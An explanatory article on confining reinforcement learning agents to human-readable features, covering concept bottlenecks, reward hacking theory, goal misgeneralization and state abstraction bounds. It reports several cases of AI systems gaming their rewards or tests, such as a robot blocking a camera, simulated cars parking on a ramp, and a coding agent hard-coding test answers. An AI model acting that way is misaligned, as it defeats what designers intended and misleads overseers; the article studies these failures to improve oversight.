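# Confining AI Agents to Human-Readable State Features: What It Does for Alignment and What It Costs

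## What it means to confine an agent to chosen features

An AI agent that learns by trial and error usually takes in raw input, such as the pixels of a screen, and learns during training which parts of it matter. Some designers instead decide what matters themselves. They write a short list of features that people can name, such as "distance to the ball" or "the door is open", and build the agent to choose every action using only the values of those features. They hope this will give the agent fewer ways to exploit a badly written goal and let people inspect and correct it. The risk is that the designers leave out something important, which the agent then cannot take into account.

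### Reinforcement learning

Most such agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. In the Atari game Pong, for example, two paddles knock a ball back and forth across a screen. At each time step the game is in some state, written s, which covers everything that affects what happens next: the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles, and the score. The agent picks an action, written a, which is to move up, move down or stay put. The game then moves to a new state and returns a reward of +1 if the agent wins a point, −1 if it loses one, and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule by which it picks an action from what it observes. Training adjusts that rule so that it brings in more reward.

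Rewards often arrive late. A paddle that sets off in the wrong direction loses the point only when the ball gets there. Reinforcement learning deals with delay through a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward once for every step of waiting. The long-run value of an action, which Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, define in the standard way, is then

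Q(s, a) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a.

Here R is the reward at each step, E is the average over chance events, and the agent follows its policy after the first action. With γ = 0.9, a point lost ten steps from now counts as −0.9¹⁰, or about −0.35. If the ball is heading for the top of the screen and moving the paddle down now means missing it ten steps later, Q(s, down) is roughly −0.35, ignoring anything after the lost point. Q(s, up) is higher because the paddle may still reach the ball. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest long-run value.

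### The feature map

An unconfined agent applies its policy to the raw input. For Atari games the customary input is the last four frames of the screen, reduced to 84 by 84 pixels without colour, which comes to 28,224 numbers. A confined agent has a function in front of the policy. This feature map, g, turns the full state into the named features, and the policy reads nothing else:

state s → features g(s) → action π(g(s))

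*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) provides a version of the Atari games that supplies such features ready-made. It uses an object-centric description, which lists the objects in each scene with their category, position, size and colour. The paper's agents received the horizontal and vertical position of each moving object in the last two frames. Pong has three moving objects, the ball and the two paddles, so a Pong agent received 12 numbers instead of 28,224 pixel values. Across eight games, these agents scored at least as well as agents trained on pixels.

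Features can also be yes-or-no statements, which is how Raman and colleagues treat them. A designer might describe Pong with "the ball is above my paddle", "the ball is below my paddle" and "the ball is coming towards me". With k statements, the agent can distinguish at most 2ᵏ situations. For these three statements, a person could write out the whole policy in a table of at most eight rows. A feature whose meaning people can state is called a concept. An extractor is the component that computes concepts from raw input.

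Under the formula π(g(s)), the agent has to treat two states alike if the feature map gives the same output for both, unless its designers also give it a memory of earlier steps. For example, the Pong player with three statements cannot distinguish a fast ball from a slow one. This is a flaw only if ball speed matters for play.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers first used named features in reinforcement learning to help agents learn faster. *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) describes the world as objects with attributes and relations. In its main example, a taxi collects a passenger on a small grid, and the effect of each move depends on seven true-or-false terms: whether the taxi touches a wall on each of its four sides, whether it is on the passenger's square, whether it is on the destination, and whether the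 passenger is aboard. Once an agent learns that a wall to the north blocks a move north, it can apply this everywhere on the grid, whereas an agent that treats each square separately has to learn about each wall by hitting it.

Seven years later, an agent did well without hand-picked features. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes the deep Q-network, a Google DeepMind agent that received only the screen's pixels, the available actions and the score. Using the same network design and settings for every game, it outperformed earlier machine learning methods in 43 of 49 Atari games. For games like these, designers no longer had much reason to pick features by hand if they cared only about performance.

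Named features came back as a means of oversight, in image classification. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a network to grade arthritis in knee x-rays in two stages. It first predicts ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and then computes the grade from those ten values alone. The layer of concepts is called a concept bottleneck because all information must pass through it before the decision. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artifact of the image can overwrite that value, which changes the grade. Earlier models of this type, from 2009, were less accurate than ordinary networks. Koh and colleagues found that the gap had mostly closed. Their best bottleneck model had a slightly smaller error than a standard network on the x-rays (0.418 against 0.441) and a slightly larger one in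 identifying bird species from photographs (19.9% wrong against 17.5%).

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the design to agents, to their knowledge for the first time. Their robots played a team game of tag and chose actions using concepts such as which opponent to pursue and whether that opponent was within reach. Later examples include SCoBots, an Atari agent by Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. *CDE* (2025), a paper on using concepts to guide an agent's exploration, points out that this line of work is limited because someone has to define the concepts beforehand, and the right ones may differ from one environment to the next.

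### Policy, reward and overseer

Designers can confine three parts of a system to chosen features. They can restrict what the policy reads, as described above. They can restrict the inputs of the reward, for instance by subtracting points in proportion to the paddle's distance from the ball and ignoring everything else. They can also restrict what the human overseer sees, by showing a few named values instead of the raw scene and the network's internal numbers.

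An agent's policy, its reward and human inspection of it often rely on the same features, but they don't have to. In SCoBots, the policy, any extra reward an expert writes, and the expert's inspection of the agent all use the same concepts. By contrast, the deep Q-network took every pixel as input, while its reward came from one named quantity, the score. The agents in *OCAtari* received only the positions of moving objects, so their input did not include the score on which their reward depended.

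The overseer's view can also differ from the policy's input, and this is easier to miss. In one version of the tag-playing robots, the policy received the concepts together with a "residual", a set of unnamed numbers meant to carry whatever the concepts left out. People could watch and correct the concepts but could not correct the residual. Zabounidis and colleagues conjecture that a larger residual lets the policy rely less on the concepts, so the concepts explain less. Koh and colleagues describe a more extreme arrangement, in which a network learns to predict concepts as a side task but does not use them to compute its answer. The network looks to its overseer as if it is confined to those concepts, but changing them has no effect on its answer.

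The inputs to the reward can also cause problems. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that was meant to grasp an object. It fooled the model that assigned the reward by placing itself between the object and the camera.

### A wrong reward and a wrong cue

That robot was reward hacking. The true reward is what designers want, and the proxy reward is the imperfect measure of it that they train the agent on. Reward hacking, sometimes called specification gaming, means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward. Under Skalse and colleagues' formal definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

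Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic then earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner values these plans at 1 and 2. The proxy is hackable because it reverses the owner's ranking of the two plans. A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom reverses no pair of plans. Leaving something out of a reward is therefore sometimes harmless, but it takes some care to tell when.

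An agent can also learn the wrong behavior when its reward is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video-game agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin lay at the end of the level. When experimenters moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the end anyway. It had learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but stops doing so when conditions change. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues use that term for cases where a system competently pursues the wrong goal despite a correct specification.

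*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes specification gaming, where the specification is incorrect, from goal misgeneralization, where it is underspecified. Underspecified means that several goals fit the training data equally well and lead to different behavior only on new data. Papers use these terms differently, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists under-specification as a common cause of a wrong reward. The same paper notes that both failures can occur in one system.

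Confinement works differently in each case. To prevent a shortcut, designers can remove the cue from the feature list. An agent that receives its distance to the coin but nothing about the end of the level cannot steer by the end of the level, unless another feature reveals where that is, as the agent's own horizontal position might. But designers have to suspect the cue first, which is difficult, and shortcuts turn up in unlikely places. Delfosse and colleagues found one in Pong, where agents followed the opponent's paddle and paid too little attention to the ball.

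It is less clear which features, if any, could be removed from the list to prevent reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues mention a well-known example in which a boat in a racing game went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. Limiting the agent to a list of features would prevent this only if circling required some information that racing did not.

### The hope and the worry

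The strongest argument for confinement does not depend on training going well. A policy cannot act on information it never receives, however long training runs and however much reward the information would bring. This rules out any exploit or shortcut that needs the missing information, including ones nobody has thought of. The set of situations the policy must handle may also be small enough to check in full. With five yes-or-no concepts, for example, there are at most 32.

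Raman and colleagues argue that when the agent makes a poor decision, people can trace it to a concept that the extractor got wrong and correct the value while the agent is running. Explaining an ordinary network after the fact is less reliable. Koh and colleagues tried to read the x-ray concepts out of a standard network's internal values and got an average error of 0.68, against about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. Confining the agent may also reduce its performance only modestly. SCoBots matched or beat pixel-based agents on nine Atari games, although in those tests *OCAtari* supplied the object descriptions, so the agents did not have to find the objects on the screen.

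If the feature list omits something that matters, the agent cannot respond to it, and more training on the same features will not help. Raman and colleagues describe the result as an agent that confuses states requiring different actions. They say practitioners mostly choose concepts by hand, through trial and error, with no guarantee of performance. Zabounidis and colleagues describe the assumption that the concepts alone are enough for choosing well as strict in practice. An omission can look reasonable when the designers make it. Object lists for Atari games, for example, tend to leave out fixed scenery as background. This does no harm in Pong, because an agent can learn the position of the unchanging walls during training. In MsPacman, however, the scenery is the maze, and Delfosse and colleagues warn that an agent may struggle to learn its layout without seeing it.

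A learned concept may also not match its name. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined bottleneck models on the same x-ray and bird tasks and found that the learned concepts need not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. The result depends heavily on how much weight training gives to getting the concepts right. Still, the number a radiologist sees labeled "bone spur" could track something else in the x-ray.

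An agent that cannot see the maze will score poorly, and its designers will notice. A missing feature is more serious when the policy, the reward and the overseer all depend on the same feature list. Suppose a warehouse robot's list covers shelves, boxes and battery charge but not people. The robot has no way to avoid a person in the aisle and loses no reward for hitting one. Its supervisors watch the same list, so they see nothing unusual.

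## Deciding whether confinement can prevent reward hacking

Confining an agent to a short list of features sometimes stops it from exploiting a flawed reward. The agent has fewer policies to choose from, and some of the policies it loses may be hacks. But an exploit survives if it works without the information the list leaves out, as several well-documented ones do.

### When two rewards must conflict

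Whether a proxy reward is hackable depends on which policies the agent could follow, since the reversed pair has to be among them. Let T(π) be the discounted total that a policy π earns on average under the true reward, and P(π) the same total under the proxy. A reversed pair is then some π and π′ with

T(π) > T(π′) and P(π) < P(π′).

A proxy that gives every policy the same total reward cannot be hacked, but it is useless for training. A proxy that ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does is also safe, but designers who could write one would not have a reward hacking problem. Designers want a proxy between these extremes that is simpler than the true reward and still safe.

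Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues rules this out for an agent that can follow any policy, including policies that choose actions at random. The reason is geometric. A policy's total depends only on how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less:

T(π) = sum over all s and a of R(s, a) × (discounted number of times π takes a in s).

Each policy is therefore a point in a space with one axis for every state-action pair, and a reward is a direction in that space, with policies further along it earning more. If the true reward and the proxy point in different directions, some small step increases the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward. An agent that can make any small change to its action probabilities can take that step.

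The theorem applies to every set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a policy together with all the policies sufficiently close to it. On such a set, two non-constant rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. The theorem still applies if we keep only the good policies, because the policies within a fixed margin of the best still contain an open set, as do the almost deterministic policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later derived the same theorem as a special case of a result that also covers agents planning with a faulty model of the world.

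Theorem 2 is more encouraging. It concerns finite sets of policies, such as the deterministic ones, which always take the same action in the same state. If the set meets a certain condition, then for any true reward there is a proxy that is unhackable, is not constant, and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues required only that two policies in the set behave differently, which is not quite enough. If the set has just two policies and the true reward prefers one of them, a proxy can only rank them the same way, reverse them or rank them equally, and none of these options meets all three requirements. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Most larger sets meet it.

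The proof constructs this proxy by gradually turning the direction of the true reward towards its opposite. At some point the ranking of two policies must reverse, and just before it does, they tie. The reward at the first tie is a safe proxy. It ranks policies as the true reward does, except that it treats the tied policies as equal. Designers cannot use this method unless they already know the true reward.

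### What a feature list takes away

Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in practice, people must limit either the set of possible policies or the optimisation to prevent reward hacking, unless they stop optimising rewards altogether. Confinement limits the set to policies that act alike in any two states with the same features. The Pong player's three yes-or-no statements have eight possible combinations, so with three actions it has 3⁸, or 6,561, deterministic policies. A player with the same three actions that could tell just 1,000 states apart would have 3¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 478 digits.

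Removing policies can never make an unhackable proxy hackable. Hacking requires two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, and removing policies can't create such a pair. This advantage is limited, because a proxy can be unhackable even when the agent behaves badly. If only one policy remains, for example, the proxy is unhackable however badly that policy behaves. Theorem 2 guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists for the remaining policies, but it may well not be the one the designers are using.

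It is harder to decide whether confinement can prevent reward hacking when the agent can randomise. A confined agent of this kind still has infinitely many policies, but they contain no open set, because an agent that cannot tell two states apart cannot change its behaviour in only one of them. Theorem 1 therefore does not apply directly. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite policy sets that contain no open set. The same simplification of the true reward is safe in one and hackable in the other.

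However, Theorem 1 still applies in full if both rewards can be computed from the features and the next features depend only on the current ones and the action. The features then serve as the states of a smaller reinforcement learning problem, in which the confined agent can follow any policy. Any proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward is therefore hackable. For an agent that can randomise, confinement can prevent this only if the feature list leaves out something that affects the rewards or the next features.

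### The cleaning robot, confined

The house-cleaning robot example shows how much the success of confinement in preventing reward hacking depends on which states the features merge. In a variant by Skalse and colleagues, the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, while the proxy counts every clean room as 1. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom scores 2 on the proxy and is worth 2.5 to the owner, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 1 and is worth 3. The robot has eight possible plans, and of the 28 pairs of plans, this is the only one that the two rewards rank in opposite orders.

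Suppose we confine the robot so that, as it enters each room in turn, it can use only a few features of the room to decide whether to clean it. If the features do not distinguish two rooms, it must clean both or neither. That leaves four deterministic plans. The table gives the proxy total first and the true total second.

| Rooms with the same features | Clean nothing | Clean only the other room | Clean only the merged pair | Clean everything | Is the proxy hackable? |
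|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 4.5 | 3, 5.5 | No |
| Attic and kitchen | 0, 0 | 1, 1.5 | 2, 4 | 3, 5.5 | No |
| Attic and bedroom | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 2, 2.5 | 3, 5.5 | Yes |

The hack consists of cleaning two less valuable rooms instead of the kitchen. Merging the kitchen with either of those rooms prevents the hack, but merging the two less valuable rooms with each other does not. So a designer has to know that the kitchen is the most valuable room to choose the right features, and a designer who knows that could correct the proxy instead. Merging the kitchen with another room can also make the robot perform worse. If it has time to clean only one room and can't tell the bedroom from the kitchen, it can no longer choose the kitchen, and the best it can do is clean the attic.

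Random policies make the hack possible again even when the features merge bedroom and kitchen. A robot that always cleans the attic and cleans the merged pair with probability 0.3 has a proxy total of 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6 and a true total of 1 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 2.35. If it skips the attic and cleans the pair with probability 0.6, the totals are 1.2 and 2.7. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy total but lowers the true one. More generally, reducing the chance of cleaning the pair by 0.1 lowers the proxy total by 0.2 and the true total by 0.45. Increasing the chance of cleaning the attic by anything between 0.2 and 0.45 at the same time then raises the proxy total while still lowering the true one.

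This matters because many training methods adjust action probabilities gradually, so they pass through random policies on the way to a deterministic one. But cleaning everything is the best plan under both rewards, so a robot with enough time to clean all three rooms would do what its owner wanted if it trained for long enough. Skalse and colleagues add that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. Their definition counts every reversal, however small and however unlikely the agent is to encounter it.

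### What an agent can read and what it can affect

A feature list limits what an agent can condition its actions on, but not what those actions can affect. A warehouse robot with no feature for people can still run into a person. Similarly, an agent with no information about a flaw in its reward can still take the action that exploits the flaw, and will learn to do so if that action earns enough reward on average.

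Suppose that honest work on a task pays 10. An exploit pays 50 if a certain flaw is open and costs 10 if it is closed. An agent whose features show the state of the flaw will exploit it whenever it is open and work honestly otherwise. A blind agent, whose features don't show this, has to do the same thing every time. If the flaw is open with probability p, exploiting earns on average

50p − 10(1 − p) = 60p − 10,

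which is more than honest work pays when p is above one third. With the flaw open 10% of the time, the exploit earns −4 on average, so the blind agent abstains and confinement has prevented the hack. With the flaw open 50% of the time, the exploit earns 20 and the blind agent tries it on every task. An agent that could see the flaw would at least have worked honestly on the other half. Here the owner gets less honest work because of the confinement.

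The missing features may also make honest work harder. If the flaw is open 25% of the time, the exploit yields an average reward of 5, and the blind agent still prefers honest work, which yields 10. But if the list also leaves out something the agent needs to do the job well, honest work might yield only 4. The exploit would then be the better choice, even though the flaw hasn't changed.

A blind agent may also be able to detect the flaw by trying it. Suppose the flaw has a 10% chance of being open and stays open or closed for n tasks in a row, and the agent's features include its most recent reward. The agent can try the exploit once, continue if it receives 50, and return to honest work if it loses 10. Ignoring discounting, this earns 14n − 18 on average, against 10n for honest work throughout, so it does better when n is at least five. To prevent this, designers would have to remove the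 reward as well as the flaw from what the agent can read or remember. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five language models in text-based games and found a related pattern. When the models kept a memory from one game to the next, hacking tended to recur once it had started.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested that an agent would find its reward difficult to hack if it were prevented from understanding how that reward is generated. The same paper mentions a cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. This exploit requires hardly any understanding, since the robot only has to learn that closing its eyes earns reward.

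Repairing a flaw stops both sighted and blind agents from exploiting it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacks into those that exploit a badly written reward and those that exploit bugs or missing constraints in the environment, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. Designers usually revise a bad reward and fix a buggy environment. In the example above, fixing enough bugs to lower p from 50% to 20% would make the blind agent behave honestly, but a sighted agent would keep exploiting the bugs that remained. Confinement seems most useful as a supplement to such repairs, against flaws that are already rare and that the agent cannot test for.

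### Experiments on capability and observation

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) describe the best-known experiments on what makes agents hack more in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. The experiments covered four settings: simulated road traffic, the response to a COVID epidemic, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine flawed proxies across these settings, trained each agent on one, and then scored it on the true reward. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced one measure with another, and one measured the right thing in too small an area.

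The agents differed in capability mainly through the size of their neural networks, which varied by two to four orders of magnitude. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks led to a lower true reward. In four of those five, the drop was abrupt because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour beyond a certain network size. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. Its designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy measured average speed. Agents with smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the many cars on the motorway never had to brake. This raised the average speed, but it also lengthened the average commute because the cars on the ramp never arrived.

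For each car it controlled, this agent received the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind. A designer of a confined agent might choose a similar set of six named numbers. These inputs were enough for the hack, and stopping on a ramp hardly requires even those. All five harmful proxies were in the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations, whose agents read fairly short lists of meaningful quantities. In Riverraid, where the agent read pixels, neither proxy lowered the true reward as networks grew, although longer training did lower it in one test. These results show that named features are not enough to prevent reward hacking, but the settings differ in too many ways to show that such features encourage it.

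Pan and colleagues also varied how accurately an agent observed a simulated epidemic. The agent set the strictness of social distancing each day and saw test results instead of true infection numbers. Its proxy reward counted infections and the severity of restrictions but ignored political cost, which was part of the true reward. When the researchers extended random testing to a larger share of the population, the agent saw the epidemic more accurately, but its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell slightly. This is mild support for confinement, since the agent did a little less harm with poorer information. But the effect was small and comes from one simulation, and the experiment changed the accuracy of an observation without changing which observations the agent received.

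Limiting the precision of actions had a similar effect. In the traffic simulation, the researchers rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell. A designer worried about a particular exploit could therefore restrict what the agent can do, instead of or as well as what it can read.

No published experiment appears to vary only the feature list while keeping a flawed reward fixed. The traffic simulation would suit this experiment. Researchers could keep average speed as the proxy reward, train the same network with more or fewer named readings, and record how often it blocks the ramp. Until someone does this, the claim that confinement reduces reward hacking in practice rests on the theory and indirect evidence like the epidemic test.

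### Do more capable agents hack more?

Results from 2026 complicate the idea that capability always increases hacking. If it did, handicapping an agent with a short feature list would be a fairly safe way to reduce hacking. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. The researchers measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

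Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, and stronger models had smaller gaps than weaker ones, though never zero. The gap grew with task size. The largest was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. In one run, an agent asked to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines of code that looked up memorised answers to the test inputs. However, a gap can also come from honest failure, because a weak model that can't make the parts of a program work together will score the same as one that never tried.

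*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models hacked less, but a model with 32 billion parameters still had a hacking rate of 11.9% in the most favourable setting. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found that, for most models and games, hacking became more frequent as tasks became harder.

Zhao and colleagues' results probably differ from Pan and colleagues' because the two studies used different kinds of proxy. In Zhao and colleagues' tasks, a program that meets the specification also passes every visible test, so a capable agent can earn full reward honestly, while a weak one may have to cheat. In the motorway simulation, honest merging earned less than blocking the ramp, and more capable agents discovered this. The coding agents read free text, not a fixed list of features, so the comparison with confined agents is only an analogy. Still, it suggests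 that confinement is riskier when honest work can earn the highest proxy reward but is difficult. Removing features the agent needs may then push it towards cheating, as in the example where honest work earned only 4.

### Limiting optimisation instead

The other remedy that Skalse and colleagues name is to limit optimisation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that, across a wide range of environments, optimising a proxy too hard eventually lowers the true reward, which is a reason to stop early or restrain the agent. One way to restrain it is to have training consider less of the future. In an experiment in *MONA* (2025), a camera monitored an agent moving boxes, and the agent could hack its reward by first blocking the camera with one, two or three boxes, depending on the version. The more boxes the hack required, the further ahead the researchers could let the agent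 optimise without it learning to hack. They note that in practice designers will not know how complicated the hack is and will have to guess cautiously. Designers of a feature list similarly have to guess what information a hack would need.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the most general argument for limiting an agent's capability. They consider an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and maximises a proxy that depends only on outcomes. An outcome is everything that follows from the agent's policy, such as the whole future record of a company's software. They call the result catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold, set between the value of acting in ignorance and the much lower value of pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill.

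Their Theorem 1 gives a minimum for how much information a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

information in bits ≥ D / a.

Here a is the average probability across environments that a capable agent can bring about the most attainable outcome if it tries. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. If the threshold is 0.5, the arbitrary goal yields about 0.01, and a is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers for realistic outcomes, because a proxy must identify many safe outcomes before the agent is likely to find one it can reach. The theorem makes the strong assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, and they relax it only by letting groups of outcomes share a value.

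Their Theorem 3, which they name Goldilocks' Law, is about constraining the agent. However little information the designers can provide, there is some proxy and some limit on optimisation with which the agent does better than the best policy chosen in ignorance. The only condition is that the equally good policies available in ignorance sometimes turn out to differ in value. The limit takes the form of a penalty. The agent chooses a probability distribution over policies that maximises

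λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from the starting distribution),

where the starting distribution spreads its probability evenly over the best uninformed policies, and a smaller λ holds the agent closer to it.

This result is sometimes relevant to confined agents, but it does not cover them. Marklund and colleagues describe staying close to a starting policy, and stopping training early, as ways of limiting what an agent learns about its environment. A feature list does something similar, but it does not keep the agent close to any starting policy. The motorway agent had only six readings per car, but it could still optimise the proxy as far as those readings allowed, and it parked on the ramp. Designers could add the penalty to a confined agent to limit how hard it optimises, but they would still have to find a suitable λ by experiment, because the theorem shows only that one exists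 for some proxy, which may not be theirs.

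## Choosing features that keep the agent competent

Giving the bedroom and the kitchen the same features stopped the cleaning robot's hack, but it also left the robot unable to choose the kitchen when it had time for only one room. To keep an agent competent, designers need to know which states it can treat alike without losing much reward. Researchers studied this question as "state abstraction" well before anyone used named features for oversight. They mostly wanted to shrink problems so computers could solve them faster, but their results apply to any feature map.

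### Which states an agent can treat alike

Features that keep the agent competent are sometimes easy to choose. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) describes a grid of ten rows and four columns where an agent can move left, right or up and earns a reward only at the top. Moving up is always best, and the value of every action depends only on the row. A feature map that keeps only the row therefore reduces 40 states to 10 without losing the agent any reward.

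For less obvious cases, *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sets out five rules for merging states, which here means giving them the same features. The table lists the rules from strictest to loosest, with the guarantees summarised in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same researchers. Each rule allows every merger that the rules above it allow, and sometimes more. Q-learning, a common training method, estimates the long-run value of each action from experience.

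| Merged states must have the same... | Is the best policy for the merged problem also best in the original? | Does Q-learning end with an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| rewards, and chances of moving to each merged group | Yes | Yes |
| long-run value for every action, under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| long-run value for every action, under the optimal policy (Q-values) | Yes | Yes |
| best action, and value of that action | Yes | Yes, though its estimates may never settle |
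| best action | Not always | Not always |

The last row is surprising because the agent may not find an optimal policy even though it can still follow one when the same action is best in all the merged states. Suppose it stands at a fork. The left road leads to a town where entering gives a reward of 10. The right road gives 2 on the way and leads to a town where entering gives 1. Entering is the best action in both towns, so the rule allows us to merge them. A planner that averages over the merged towns estimates a reward of 5.5 for entering either one, so it takes the right road for the extra 2 and ends up with 3 instead of 10. Q-learning can make the same mistake and then reinforce it. Once the agent mostly visits the town with the lower reward, its estimate for both towns falls towards 1, and the left road looks even worse.

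Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search over whole policies may still work in such cases. At the fork, one of these methods would compare the actual totals, 10 and 3, and go left.

The choice of rule also affects how many features the agent keeps. Walsh and colleagues tested three of the rules on a small grid world whose state consisted of two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Changing the colour was never useful, but the penalty for doing so was larger for some colours than for others. Merging states with equal Q-values therefore kept the colour and both coordinates. Merging states with the same best action and the same value for that action kept only the coordinates, which were enough to plan optimally. Merging states by best action alone kept a single coordinate, and planning with it gave a worse policy. A designer who insists on equal Q-values may keep features that never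 change what the agent should do.

### When the next state depends on the past

Most reinforcement learning methods assume that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. This is the Markov property. It gives its name to the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard formal model of a reinforcement learning problem. Merging states can break this property. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives an example with five states. The agent's first action takes it to one of two middle states. The same second action then earns 0 from one and 1 from the other. If we merge the middle states, the reward for the second action depends on the first action.

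A slightly larger example shows how this can ruin a policy without memory. A delivery robot works in a corridor of three squares, with a depot at the left end and a customer at the right end. It picks up a parcel whenever it reaches the depot, and earns 1 whenever it reaches the customer with a parcel. Its only feature is its position. In the middle square it should go right if it is loaded and left if it is empty, but its position is the same in both cases. If it always goes right, it delivers one parcel and then moves back and forth between the customer and the middle square forever. If it always goes left, it delivers nothing. The best it can do is choose at random. With equal chances, it takes eight steps per delivery on average, compared with four if its features also included whether it was loaded.

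Here designers can fix the feature list without adding the parcel to it. If the robot also remembers which square it came from, it can work out whether it is loaded, because a robot that has just left the depot must be carrying a parcel. This is one reason agents for Atari games usually receive several frames instead of one.

The corridor also shows that training can be unstable because the learner is estimating numbers that depend on its own behaviour. While the robot chooses at random, half of its moves right from the middle square earn a reward. If it then always goes right, these moves soon earn nothing. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) makes the general point that the average reward and transitions of a merged state change whenever the agent's policy changes, because the agent then spends its time in different underlying states.

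Abel also proves that a learner can fail with a feature map that permits a nearly optimal policy. His example has three states in a row. Staying in the last state earns the full reward, and staying in either of the others earns 0.001. Going right is best in the first two states and their action values are close, so merging them loses almost no reward. Abel paired this feature map with R-Max, a learning method that tries each action a set number of times before using its estimates. R-Max tried left, right and stay in rotation, which moved it back and forth between the first two states. It therefore estimated that the last state was unreachable, and its policy earned only 0.001. Designers therefore have to test whether their training method finds a good policy with the features they chose.

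But losing the Markov property is not always harmful. Merging states with equal Q-values can destroy the property, yet Q-learning still learns an optimal policy. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) also points out that near-optimal performance does not require the property, but warns that a coarse enough feature map can leave an agent arbitrarily worse off.

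### How much reward a feature list can cost

States with exactly equal action values are rare outside tidy grids. In one of the test problems of Abel and colleagues, with 100 states and random transitions, no two states had the same Q-values. They therefore let merged states differ a little. The abstraction error ε is the largest difference in the long-run value of any action between two states that the features merge:

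ε = max |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|, over all actions a and all s, s′ with g(s) = g(s′).

Here Q is the value under the optimal policy. If an agent follows the best policy for the merged problem, then from any starting state its loss compared with an unconfined optimal agent satisfies

loss ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)².

The proof has three steps. First, averaging over merged states distorts the estimated value of an action by at most ε/(1 − γ). Second, the action that looks best can be worse than the true best by up to twice that, because the agent may overestimate the action it picks and underestimate the one it rejects. Third, the agent may make such a mistake at every step, and summing the discounted mistakes multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ).

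This guarantee is weak for realistic numbers. Abel and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 no policy is worth more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and an agent cannot lose more than that. An abstraction error ε of 0.1 gives a bound of 2 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 20, which rules nothing out. The bound is informative only when ε is below 0.05. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1, designers need ε to be at most 0.005, so the features may merge only states whose action values agree to within one part in 2,000 of the maximum. With γ = 0.99, the maximum is 100, and the same guarantee requires agreement to within one part in 2 million.

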